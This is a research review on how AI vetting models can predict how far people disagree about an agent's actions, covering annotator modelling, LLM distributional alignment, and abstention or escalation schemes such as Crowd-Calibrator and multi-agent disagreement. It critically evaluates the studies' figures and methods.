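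For new texts and annotators seen in training, adding demographics to the text improved predictions a little, and adding the annotator's ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, no added information noticeably improved predictions over the text alone. The model was mostly using demographics to identify individual annotators, since the earlier demographic gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, while people with common combinations gained very little.

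An ID can't help with a newcomer, but a few of the newcomer's earlier judgments might. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained on half of the raters in each dataset and tested on the other half. For each new rater, the model received no information, demographics, some earlier ratings, or a "value profile", which is a description of the person's values that a language model inferred from those ratings. They measured the usable information in a description *g*(*r*) of a rater as the reduction in average loss on that rater's other ratings:

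*I* = E[−log *q*(*y* | *x*)] − E[−log *q*(*y* | *x*, *g*(*r*))]

Across the four larger datasets, past ratings improved predictions most, and value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant gain. The exception was a survey of political opinions in the United States, where party affiliation made demographics more informative than value profiles.

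These value profiles come from past ratings, so they don't show whether people's *stated* values predict their judgments. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues) provides the best evidence on that. In the study, 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated how offensive 40 online comments were, then completed a 36-item questionnaire about moral foundations. Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for larger regions.

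Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography. The 39.5% doesn't establish that, because it includes everything that distinguishes one person from another, such as a habit of giving high ratings. The questionnaire scores themselves had a modest effect. People who scored one point above their country's average on care (on a five-point scale) rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the country's average care score was larger, at 0.27. It wasn't statistically significant, but an effect of that size would be hard to detect with only 21 countries.

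Past judgments therefore look like the best predictor, with demographics well behind and stated values promising but less thoroughly tested. However, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in their 2023 toxicity study that ID codes did worse than the text alone, while demographics helped. Most of this research is also about how people perceive texts. The closest evidence on everyday conduct is Henderson's finding that comments on similar situations predict judgments better than comments that disclose demographics.

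### Testing for stereotypes

A vetting model that relies on demographics could stereotype a principal by giving them the opinion it associates with their group. Plepi and colleagues compared accuracy for men and women and for younger and older users, and found differences of no more than about two points. This comparison is a useful check on whether a model works equally well for each group, but it can't detect stereotyping, since a model could be equally accurate for men and women while making stereotyped errors about both. It also left out non-binary users, because the software that inferred gender recognized only men and women.

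Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, have a more direct test. They asked 23 language models to rate texts, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of some group, and compared each change with how much the group's real ratings differ from everyone's. If a model represents a group faithfully, the two should match. These are some results for instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests), with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

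| Rating and group | Actual difference | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models overestimated a real difference for Black annotators, predicted a difference for women that didn't exist, and got the direction of the difference wrong for Asian annotators. Asking the models for a Black annotator's view of offensiveness moved the predicted distribution further from Black annotators' real ratings, by an average of 0.3 steps on the original five-point scale. Specifying both race and gender didn't fix this, and the largest error was for Black women.

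Much of the change had little to do with how the named group differed from other annotators. On politeness, all five instructions that named a single race or gender raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings, even the one for Asian annotators, who gave lower ratings than average. The models' ratings had started too low, so raising them tended to improve the predictions anyway. A developer who checked only whether accuracy improved could wrongly conclude that the models understood the group.

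Models without instruction tuning moved closer to every group on average, so the tuning is a likely source of the problem. Each text had only about six ratings, so the group distributions for single texts are very noisy, but averages over thousands of texts are more reliable.

Neither test covers people who disagree with most of their own group. Parappan and Henao's model can't predict a different judgment for them than for the rest of the group. Scoring a model only on such people would show how often it wrongly predicts that they share the majority's judgment.

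### When a few examples are enough

A model can estimate a new principal's judgment from a few examples only if people resemble one another in ways it can learn. Suppose that 76% of people would accept each of four actions by an agent: moving a meeting, answering a colleague's email, accepting an invitation and canceling a subscription. Suppose also that a new principal has objected to the first three.

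In one population, 80% of people are "delegators", who accept actions like these 90% of the time, and 20% are "reviewers", who accept them 20% of the time. The probability of three objections is 0.1³ for a delegator and 0.8³ for a reviewer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this principal is a reviewer is

(0.2 × 0.512) / (0.2 × 0.512 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

and the predicted chance that they will accept the fourth action falls from 76% to about 21%. In another population, each person's objection to one action is unrelated to their objections to the others. The three objections then reveal nothing about the fourth action, and the prediction stays at 76%. Pooled distributions can't tell these populations apart, so the model needs data that links each person's judgments.

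Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that real populations differ in how far people fall into types. They sorted raters into a few clusters, each with its own value profile, and assigned every new rater to the cluster that best predicted their known ratings. For the safety of chatbot conversations and for political opinions, two clusters kept 60% and 51% of the usable information, respectively, and eight worked about as well as individual profiles. Clusters kept much less for hate speech and for a dataset of moral judgments. The moral dataset is the most relevant to vetting, but its "raters" are about 4,500 values rather than people, so it is little evidence of whether people fall into types.

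The study doesn't show that a few answers are enough, either. The number of known ratings ranged from two to nearly all of a person's ratings, and in the chatbot data the average rater gave about 400.

The model needs more examples from people with rare views. If only one person in a thousand were a reviewer, three objections would leave a 34% chance that the principal was one, and the model would still give the fourth action a 66% chance of acceptance. Five objections would raise the chance that the principal was a reviewer to 97%. This calculation also assumes that the model has already learned how reviewers behave, which is possible only if enough of them were among the annotators.

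A principal's approvals of actions that nearly everyone accepts do little to distinguish reviewers from delegators. A developer would learn more from the principal's judgments on actions that divide people and resemble what the agent is likely to propose. Collecting those judgments takes the principal's time, but without them the vetting model mostly predicts what other people would think.

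## Large language models as predictors of divided judgments

A developer who has no judgments to train on could ask a general-purpose language model how people would judge an action. Such models learn from much written argument about right and wrong, so they might already be able to predict which actions divide people. Russo and colleagues tested this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* with the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which pairs 1,618 stories from r/AmITheAsshole with 51,776 individual judgments, or about 32 per story.

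The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept the replies that blamed or cleared the post's author, relabeling these "unacceptable" and "acceptable". Because language models train on Reddit, a model might recall a thread instead of judging the story. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each post without the forum's slang and structure. They then asked the same model three times whether the rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never flagged.

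This filter removes stories that resemble forum posts, which may not be the same stories a model has memorized, and the remaining stories may be unusual. The retelling is a bigger problem, because Reddit users judged the original post while the models judged a summary, and some summaries don't make clear whose conduct is at issue. In one published example, a supervisor disciplines her younger sister for breaking a store rule, and nothing shows which sister wrote the post. In another, a husband berates his injured wife, who probably wrote the post, yet most of the conduct described is his. A model asked to judge "the main actor" could easily judge the wrong person. This probably accounts for some of the difference between models and people, in addition to the usual weaknesses of Reddit votes as a sample of opinion.

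### What a gap of 0.25 means

For each story, the researchers asked a model for a verdict as many times as people had voted. They then compared the shares that answered "acceptable":

Δ = |*P*_human(acceptable) − *P*_model(acceptable)|

If 60% of people accept an action and the model answers "acceptable" every time, the gap between the two acceptance rates is 0.40. The evaluation covered ten models, the newest from early 2025, and a panel that took each verdict from a randomly chosen model.

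| Prediction | Average gap | Gap where people split about evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |
| OpenAI models | 0.25 | about 0.34 |
| Claude models | 0.28 | not reported |
| Always 50% "acceptable" | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |
| Always 100% for the majority's verdict | about 0.25 | about 0.45 |

(An appendix gives slightly different figures for single models: 0.23 to 0.25 for OpenAI's and 0.29 to 0.33 for Claude.)

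The last two rows are calculated for comparison from the dataset's five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, assuming that stories are spread evenly within each level. On average, the best single models did no better than a program that ignores the story and always predicts an even split. Where people were split, the models did far worse than that program because they usually gave one answer, most often "acceptable".

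The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each level of agreement contains 323 or 324 stories, whereas most actions that an agent proposes are presumably uncontroversial. A constant prediction of 50% would be badly wrong for those actions. But contested actions are the ones for which a vetting model needs a distribution.

Telling the models to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't help. The average gap with these personas was 0.27 to 0.29.

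### Fewer values in the models' reasons

The models also had to explain each verdict. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in these explanations and in the Reddit comments, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of mentions by models and 5.5% of mentions by people.

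This comparison is between many people and a few models. Thirty-two answers from one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like 32 commenters with different experiences. The prompt also asked the models for a concise explanation, while Reddit users could write as much as they liked. Within a single story, the difference was smaller. On a scale from 0 (every mention is of the same value) to 1 (mentions are spread evenly over all the values), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

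### Dynamic Moral Profiling

To make the models' verdicts more varied, the team developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. This gives a base rate *G*_0 for each value.
2. Estimate how common each value is within a topic, such as family or work. The topic's distribution is *G_t* ~ Dirichlet(*αG*_0) with *α* = 10, which pulls it toward the base rates.
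3. Draw a random profile from the topic's distribution for each person who voted on the story. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model the story and one profile, and tell it to judge entirely by that profile. The share of "acceptable" verdicts over all the profiles is the prediction.

Step 2 usually adds the base rates to the topic's counts as if they were ten extra mentions. If loyalty accounts for 2% of mentions overall but 18 of the 90 mentions in one topic, its estimated share of that topic is (18 + 0.2) / (90 + 10), or 18.2%. A profile that emphasizes loyalty and one that emphasizes honesty could then lead to opposite verdicts on whether to report a friend's affair.

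The paper's introduction states that the method improves alignment with human values by 64.3%, but that figure measures verdicts. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8 for the method. The range of values improved by only 13%, from 0.46 to 0.52 on the scale above.

Predictions improved most on contested stories, where the gap fell from 31 points to 5. This alone is weak evidence, because always predicting an even split would also be off by about 5 points on those stories. But random verdicts couldn't produce an average gap as small as 8 points over the whole dataset, so the profiles seem to create disagreement mainly where people disagree. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, did not improve on the existing methods, which suggests that the detailed values matter. Keeping the 60 values but shuffling how common they are would have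 tested this more directly.

The 5-point gap is also suspiciously small. Even a model with exactly the right probability for an evenly split story would miss the human share by about 7 points on average if that share came from 32 verdicts, just as 32 coin flips rarely give exactly 16 heads. Getting the average miss down to 5 points takes about 64 verdicts per story. Contested stories may well have attracted more votes than the rest, which could explain the small gap, but someone should replicate this result before a developer relies on it.

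The team drew the profiles from explanations of the same stories it used for testing, and it describes no separate test set. This is probably a minor problem, since a profile contains only values common in a topic, not verdicts on particular stories. A more serious limitation for vetting is that a random profile doesn't belong to a real person, so the method can't predict a particular principal's judgment.

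### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Russo and colleagues asked the models for their own verdicts, not to estimate what share of people would accept an action, and the two answers can differ. Someone who is sure that reading a partner's messages is wrong will say so every time, even if they know that 40% of their friends disagree. Similarly, asking a model for its verdict 32 times measures how consistently it gives that verdict, which needn't match its estimate of public opinion.

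There are three main ways to get a distribution from a model:

- **Repeated sampling:** ask for a verdict many times and count the answers.
- **Token probabilities:** label the options "1" and "2" and read off the probability that each label comes next. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses this method for moral choices, although the commercial models in that study didn't reveal the full distribution.
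- **Stated percentages:** ask the model to write down what share of people would choose each option.

If a model answers immediately and its temperature (a setting that controls randomness) is 1, the share of samples giving each answer approaches that answer's token probability as the number of samples grows. If the model reasons first, the token probabilities of its final answer depend on the chain of reasoning it happened to generate.

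Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared several methods on surveys of political opinions, global attitudes and interest in books. They asked models to answer as groups such as Democrats or women. Their measure was total variation, ½ Σ |*p_k* − *q_k*|, which with two options equals the gap in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. They had the model write 30 sampled answers in a row instead of making separate calls.

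| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Treating every option as equally likely gave an error of 0.363, which was lower than the error of the raw token probabilities, because they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities reduced its error to 0.273, so they did contain some information about the spread of opinion, but the same correction barely helped Llama 3. Crowd workers who guessed how groups would answer two of the three surveys had an error of 0.250, while GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.204.

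These prompts were about other people's judgments, so a model's own verdict can't be the only reason its answers are too uniform. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more basic cause. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. For some distributions, its most likely answer was over a million times as likely as the next. Recovering a 70/30 split from that ratio would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2.

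GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 distribution correctly, but that is easy when the prompt already contains the numbers. In a more informative test on 100 questions from US opinion surveys, combining answers from 100 simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46, while asking once for the percentages gave 0.22.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make sampling worse. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of training, the average error in reproducing a requested distribution rose from 0.236 before this training to 0.442 after its last stage. Developers usually want an assistant to give its best answer every time. That is reasonable for most questions, but it makes repeated sampling a poor measure of public opinion.

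Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared sampling a model's label ten times with asking it to state percentages, in 120 settings that covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Stated percentages came closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of the settings, and in 98.3% when the test included only items that divided people. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label. However, the sampling prompt asked for the *most likely* human label. A model that answered perfectly would return the same label all ten times, even for an item that split people 60/40, so the prompt partly explains why sampling matched the human distribution less well.

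These findings help explain why GPT-4.5 did so well in the study by Strimling and colleagues, who asked it to estimate people's average rating instead of giving its own. A developer should also ask a vetting model for an estimate, and should let it report that people are split. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* by Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), models judged questions without a consensus, including 100 stories from Scruples on which opinion was evenly divided. The models often stayed neutral when they answered a question directly and had "neutral" as an option. When they judged between arguments for the two sides, they were much more likely to pick a winner, even though they could declare a tie. Vetting an action is closer to this kind of judging than to open discussion, so a model that seems balanced in conversation may return one-sided verdicts on an agent's actions.

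### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning might help a model identify objections it would otherwise miss, but it might also lead the model to treat a question of opinion as having one correct answer. Ni and colleagues tested both possibilities with ordinary chat models and with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason at length through rewards for answers that a program can check.

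For ordinary models, a short chain of reasoning before the estimate usually helped. On the items that divided people, using prompts without worked examples, the average error across the five sets of labels was about 26 percentage points with no reasoning, 21 with a short chain and 25 for the reasoning models. Long reasoning therefore gave little of the benefit of a short chain. On a random sample of items, where people mostly agreed, the results were mixed. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

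Even an error of 21 points is poor here. The minority's share was between a third and a half on every item, so always predicting 50% would have been off by at most 17 points.

To see what was going wrong, the team read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labeling instructions and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered how people with different backgrounds might react. A vetting model that did this with the calendar change might reason about whether the principal's words authorized the move and overlook people who would find it presumptuous anyway.

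The length of a model's reasoning may help predict how much people disagree. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that models tended to reason longer about questions on which people's answers varied more, with a correlation of 0.44 across all models combined. The same models rarely gave the middling ratings that people often chose. The questions were about how likely something was, so it is unclear whether the correlation holds for moral judgments.

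### Results from newer models

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models ambiguous dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They sampled 60 answers per dilemma, varying the wording and the order of the options. For most developers, newer models followed the rule more consistently than older ones, and turning on reasoning made little difference. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas and sorted the responses into rule-following, ambiguous and rule-breaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers fell into the same category as people's on half of the dilemmas, and those of the best model, the older GPT-4o-mini, did so on 65%. If newer models continue to become more consistent, sampling them repeatedly will be even less useful for estimating how divided people are.

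*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes more recent models but tests them on economic games and personality surveys. The standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's predictions was 53% of the human one, compared with 63% for GPT 5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These percentages exaggerate how much the models underestimate the variation in people's answers. In most of the tasks, the model predicts one person's answer from limited information about them, and good predictions vary less than the answers themselves. If the information explains a quarter of the variance between people, the best predictions will have only half the standard deviation of the human answers. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93% but ranked 18th of 20 models at predicting individuals, so a model can match the spread of human answers without predicting individuals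 well.

### Similar verdicts for different reasons

Frontier models are much better at predicting the majority's verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of 500 moral questions adapted from the ETHICS dataset. Each question had three annotators, and pairs of them agreed 88.1% of the time. By this measure, the models look about as reliable as another annotator.

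The study also asked people and models to choose the principles behind their verdicts, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of principles by dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If one annotator chooses harm and respect and another chooses harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one-third. These are the averages for everyday moral questions:

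| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| One frontier model with another | 0.687 |
| One person with another | 0.420 |
| A person with a model | 0.350 |

People's reasons overlapped almost as much with the models' reasons as with other people's. The overlap among frontier models, which came from three companies, was unusually high. The models cited respect more often than people did, and truthfulness and promise-keeping less often. In one question about duties, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

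The annotators were five people with similar Central European backgrounds, so a broader group might give even more varied reasons. And a stated reason isn't necessarily what produced a model's verdict. Still, if models from different companies tend to notice the same considerations, a panel of them will contain fewer viewpoints than its size suggests. That may be why the panel in the Moral Dilemma Dataset reduced the average gap only from 0.25 to 0.22. (Whether disagreement within a panel is a good reason to involve a person is a separate question.)

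In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion about language models. They had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick identify the moral foundations expressed in more than 100,000 texts, and compared the results with over 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The models typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. The models missed a foundation 19.4% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people, but wrongly detected one 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people.

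This doesn't contradict the weak results on contested dilemmas, because the study measures something else. It uses a version of the older Dawid–Skene method, which estimates a single true label *z_i* for each text from the annotators' answers *y_ij*:

P(*z_i* = *k*) ∝ *π_k* ∏ *θ_j*(*y_ij* | *k*)

Here *π_k* is how common label *k* is, and *θ_j* describes how often annotator *j* gives each answer when the true label is *k*. Suppose there are two equally common labels and every annotator is right 80% of the time. A three-to-two vote then gives the majority's label an 80% chance of being true. If 100 annotators split 60 to 40, the method becomes practically certain of the majority's label and treats the other 40 answers as mistakes. A high rank therefore shows that a model is good at finding the consensus, but not whether it would have predicted that 40 annotators would disagree.

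Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, used two of the same collections of texts but tried to predict the disagreement. They trained RoBERTa, the small model from the Scruples experiments, on soft labels. It predicted the spread of human labels better than a version trained on majority labels, and better than Flan-T5, a larger language model whose answers they sampled.

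Ni and colleagues also found that a small trained model can predict disagreement better than much larger models. They measured how well each model's predicted disagreement correlated with the actual disagreement among annotators. On hate speech, a small model trained on thousands of items with several human labels each reached a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted language model. The small model also did better on all three emotion tasks. On preferences between chatbot answers, however, it reached only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted model. Neither approach is reliably better, so a developer who can collect several judgments for each of thousands of everyday actions should test both a small trained model and a large prompted one.

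## Abstaining or escalating when people would disagree

Predicting that people would split over an action only helps a vetting model if the prediction changes how the case is handled. One option is to let the model decline to give a verdict. In this approach, called selective prediction, a base model makes a prediction and a separate rule decides whether to use it or abstain. The share of cases that the system answers is its coverage. A stricter rule lowers coverage but should raise accuracy on the cases the system still answers.

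The standard rule, MaxProb, abstains when the model's highest probability is below a threshold. This works only if the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts on which the annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. When it mislabeled posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", its confidence still averaged 71%. Annotators disagreed on about half of the test posts, so abstaining on exactly those would raise accuracy from 69% to 80% and halve coverage.

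### Crowd-Calibrator

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) decides when to abstain by predicting how people would vote. Its base model is RoBERTa, trained on majority labels. A second model, the crowd estimator, predicts the label distribution. The system abstains when the distance between the two models' distributions exceeds a threshold.

Training the crowd estimator for hate speech was difficult because the available datasets had at most five labels per post. The team found 24 annotators who had each labeled more than 2,000 posts, trained a small network to predict each one's labels, and combined the predictions. For sentence pairs like those in Kohli's study, they had 100 labels per pair and could train on the label distributions directly.

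Distance alone has an obvious flaw. If the base model and the predicted crowd are both at 60/40, the distance is zero and the system answers. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tested versions that add the entropy of the base model's output. With total variation as the distance, the score is

½ Σ |*p_k* − *q_k*| − Σ *q_k* log *q_k*

where *p_k* is the crowd estimator's share for verdict *k* and *q_k* is the base model's probability. These are calculated scores for five imaginary actions:

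| Base model: chance of "accept" | Predicted crowd: share who accept | Distance | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The two contested actions, with a predicted crowd of 60%, score lower than the two in the bottom rows, where nearly everyone would agree but the base model is unsure or wrong. A vetting model could follow the predicted crowd in those bottom rows. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would approve one of the contested actions. The score is a reasonable guide to when the base model's verdict is unreliable, but it doesn't distinguish contested actions from the base model's mistakes.

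The system can abstain because of model errors as well as on cases where people would disagree. In two published examples, it declined to judge a tweet that said men are trash, which people could easily disagree about, and a sentence pair in which the base model had apparently confused parked bicycles with parked motorcycles.

### How much accuracy abstaining buys

The table shows how many cases each system could answer at a given level of accuracy. For each task, it includes one of the stronger versions of Crowd-Calibrator.

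| Task and required accuracy | MaxProb | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 85% | 88% | 87% |
| Hate speech, 90% | 69% | 70% |
| Hate speech, 95% | 48% | 46% |
| Sentence pairs, 80% | 62% | 76% |
| Sentence pairs, 90% | 8% | 36% |

On hate speech, reducing the error rate from 15% to 5% meant abstaining on about half of the posts instead of one in eight, and predicting the crowd's judgments didn't help. A baseline that trains a second model to predict whether the base model is right did about as well as MaxProb. On sentence pairs, Crowd-Calibrator did much better, but the test set had only 312 pairs, so MaxProb's 8% is about 26 of them.

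The 100 labels per sentence pair probably explain much of the difference. Another likely reason is that Khurana and colleagues merged "hateful" and "offensive" into one label to combine HateXplain with a second dataset. In the test posts that Muhumuza and colleagues examined, 43% of the disputes were entirely between those two labels. Merging the labels makes those verdicts unanimous, which leaves less disagreement for a crowd estimator to predict.

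Crowd-Calibrator beat both baselines on three hate-speech datasets it hadn't trained on. Khurana and colleagues compared the systems by the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. The largest gain was from 0.57 to 0.73 on HateCheck, a set of functional tests, and the other two gains were about 0.02. For each dataset, they reported results for the group of annotators that gave the best results, so these figures are somewhat flattering. Functional tests presumably have fairly clear answers, which suggests the large gain came from catching the base model's errors rather than from identifying divisive posts.

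All these results measure accuracy against the majority label. They don't show directly whether the declined cases were the ones that divided people.

A developer could instead train a model to predict disagreement directly. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with predicting each annotator's labels and checking whether they differed, using arguments that annotators had labeled with the values behind them. The direct models had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.80, where F1 combines the share of flagged arguments that were disputed with the share of disputed arguments that were flagged. Predicting each annotator's labels scored only 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. The comparison covered just four annotators and favored the direct models, because the team could balance the training data only for those models. Still, the result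 is a reason for caution about inferring disagreement from models of individual annotators, as Crowd-Calibrator does for hate speech.

### Five agents and four states

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, use simulated viewpoints instead of human votes in content moderation, where the choice is to keep or remove a post. Five agents run on the same language model, but each has a prompt with a different emphasis: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression, or applying legal standards. Each agent gives a verdict with written reasons.

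A separate program computes an embedding of each agent's reasons and compares every pair by cosine similarity, which is high when two texts have similar meanings. The overall similarity for a post *c* is the average over all pairs of its *n* agents, which makes ten pairs for five agents:

*S*(*c*) = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ sim(*r_i*, *r_j*)

The program also calculates the share of agents that chose the most popular verdict. Comparing each number with a threshold gives four states, each with a default action. Wawer and Chudziak checked the states against human ratings of 600 posts. In the table, human disagreement is the spread of people's ratings, scaled from 0 to 1:

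| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Default action | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Decide, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Same | Decide | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | Seek more context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Escalate to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

Other rules can override the defaults. High-risk posts and legal requirements trigger escalation whatever the agents conclude, while low-risk posts that would be expensive to escalate get an automatic decision with explanations.

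The idea behind the last two rows is that agents who reason differently may not understand the post in the same way, so more information could help. If the agents describe the post similarly but reach different verdicts, Wawer and Chudziak think it's more likely that the agents weigh the same considerations differently. More information wouldn't settle that, so a person should decide.

The second row is a problem for the scheme, which decides automatically when the agents agree for similar reasons, even though people disagreed considerably about those posts. The average is uncertain because there were only 24 of them, but Wawer and Chudziak found a similar result in a larger test, with an average of 0.59 on 41 posts. This may be because all five agents share the underlying model's interpretation of a post and overlook whatever it overlooks. Agreement for different reasons is a safer sign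 that people would agree, and a vetting model based on this scheme should probably not approve an action just because its agents all give the same argument.

### Do the four states add anything?

Wawer and Chudziak also tested how well the scheme identified posts with high human disagreement. Its F1 was 0.548, compared with 0.503 for a simpler rule based only on how much the agents' reasons differed, and 0.401 for chance.

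These scores are less impressive than they look. The sample contained equal numbers of posts with low, medium and high disagreement, according to Wawer and Chudziak, in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a poster on an earlier version of the work. Flagging all 600 posts would therefore have a precision of one-third and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The simpler rule is no better than sending everything to a person, and the four states are only slightly better. (The chance figure is lower because it comes from flagging about half of the posts at random.)

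The F1 score is also weak evidence about whether similar reasons matter. The reported precision and recall imply that the scheme flagged about 420 posts. Only 76 posts were in the "escalate" state, so most of the flagged posts must have come from other states. The earlier version escalated every post on which the agents' verdicts differed. In that version, human disagreement wasn't statistically significantly different between the "seek context" and "escalate" states.

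In October, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) reported a stronger test with 1,000 posts, a different language model, and thresholds set on separate data. F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the simpler rule. Human disagreement averaged 0.81 when the agents gave similar reasons for different verdicts, and 0.73 when both their reasons and their verdicts differed. The advantage over the simpler rule was similar with two other language models but disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt, so it depends on giving them different viewpoints. A small classifier trained on 200 posts with human ratings did about as well, with an F1 of 0.56 and slightly better results on the other measures.

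All three versions used the same collection of hate-speech posts. The results therefore support using disagreement among prompted agents to predict human disagreement about hate speech, but they are weak evidence that the method works for everyday actions.

### Can comparing reasons separate ambiguity from values?

Predicting that people disagree is easier than explaining why. In an example from the October study, a post claims that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we" built. The agents focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. Their reasons were similar enough for the scheme to escalate the post.

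This could be a conflict between preventing harm and protecting political speech. But nobody can tell who "these people" are, and knowing might settle the matter. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge both explanations and say their method can't determine which is right. This is a much weaker claim than the June paper's, which treated this state as a sign that the agents understood the post the same way but differed over values.

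Similar reasons can't rule out ambiguity, because all the agents may lack the same fact. Suppose five agents consider moving Project Sync, and all mention that they don't know how many people are attending. Three approve the move anyway and two don't. Because their reasons are similar but their verdicts differ, the scheme would escalate the decision, even though checking the attendee list might be enough.

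Agents may also give different reasons because their values conflict. The prompts tell one agent to consider harm and another to consider free expression, so their reasons may differ even when both have interpreted the post correctly. The scheme would then look for more context when none would help. Embeddings add another source of error because they compare the topics of texts more than their conclusions.

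Human annotators' reasons are not much easier to interpret. In HateXplain, annotators highlighted the words that supported their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", 58% highlighted mostly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against careless reading. But the average overlap was about the same for pairs who agreed on the label (0.57, compared with 0.59), so the overlap may mainly reflect how few words in a post are worth highlighting. Two people can also highlight the same slur and disagree about whether the writer is reclaiming it. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. The disagreements they classed as subjective usually came from different interpretations of the comment, so ambiguity and subjectivity often occur together.

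The scheme may also look better at finding value conflicts in hate speech than it would elsewhere. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues in which subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language, so attributing every dispute in that field to subjectivity would often be right. With calendars and email, missing facts are probably a more common cause.

### Human votes or simulated viewpoints

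Crowd-Calibrator bases its predictions on real people's judgments, but for hate speech it has only 24 people, who gave no reasons for their votes, so it can't tell ambiguity from a clash of values. The five agents need no human votes and produce arguments that a person can read before deciding. However, the developer chose their viewpoints, and real people may not hold them in similar proportions, especially since language models are often poor at reproducing human splits, so a 3–2 vote among the agents is not an estimate that 60% of people would agree.

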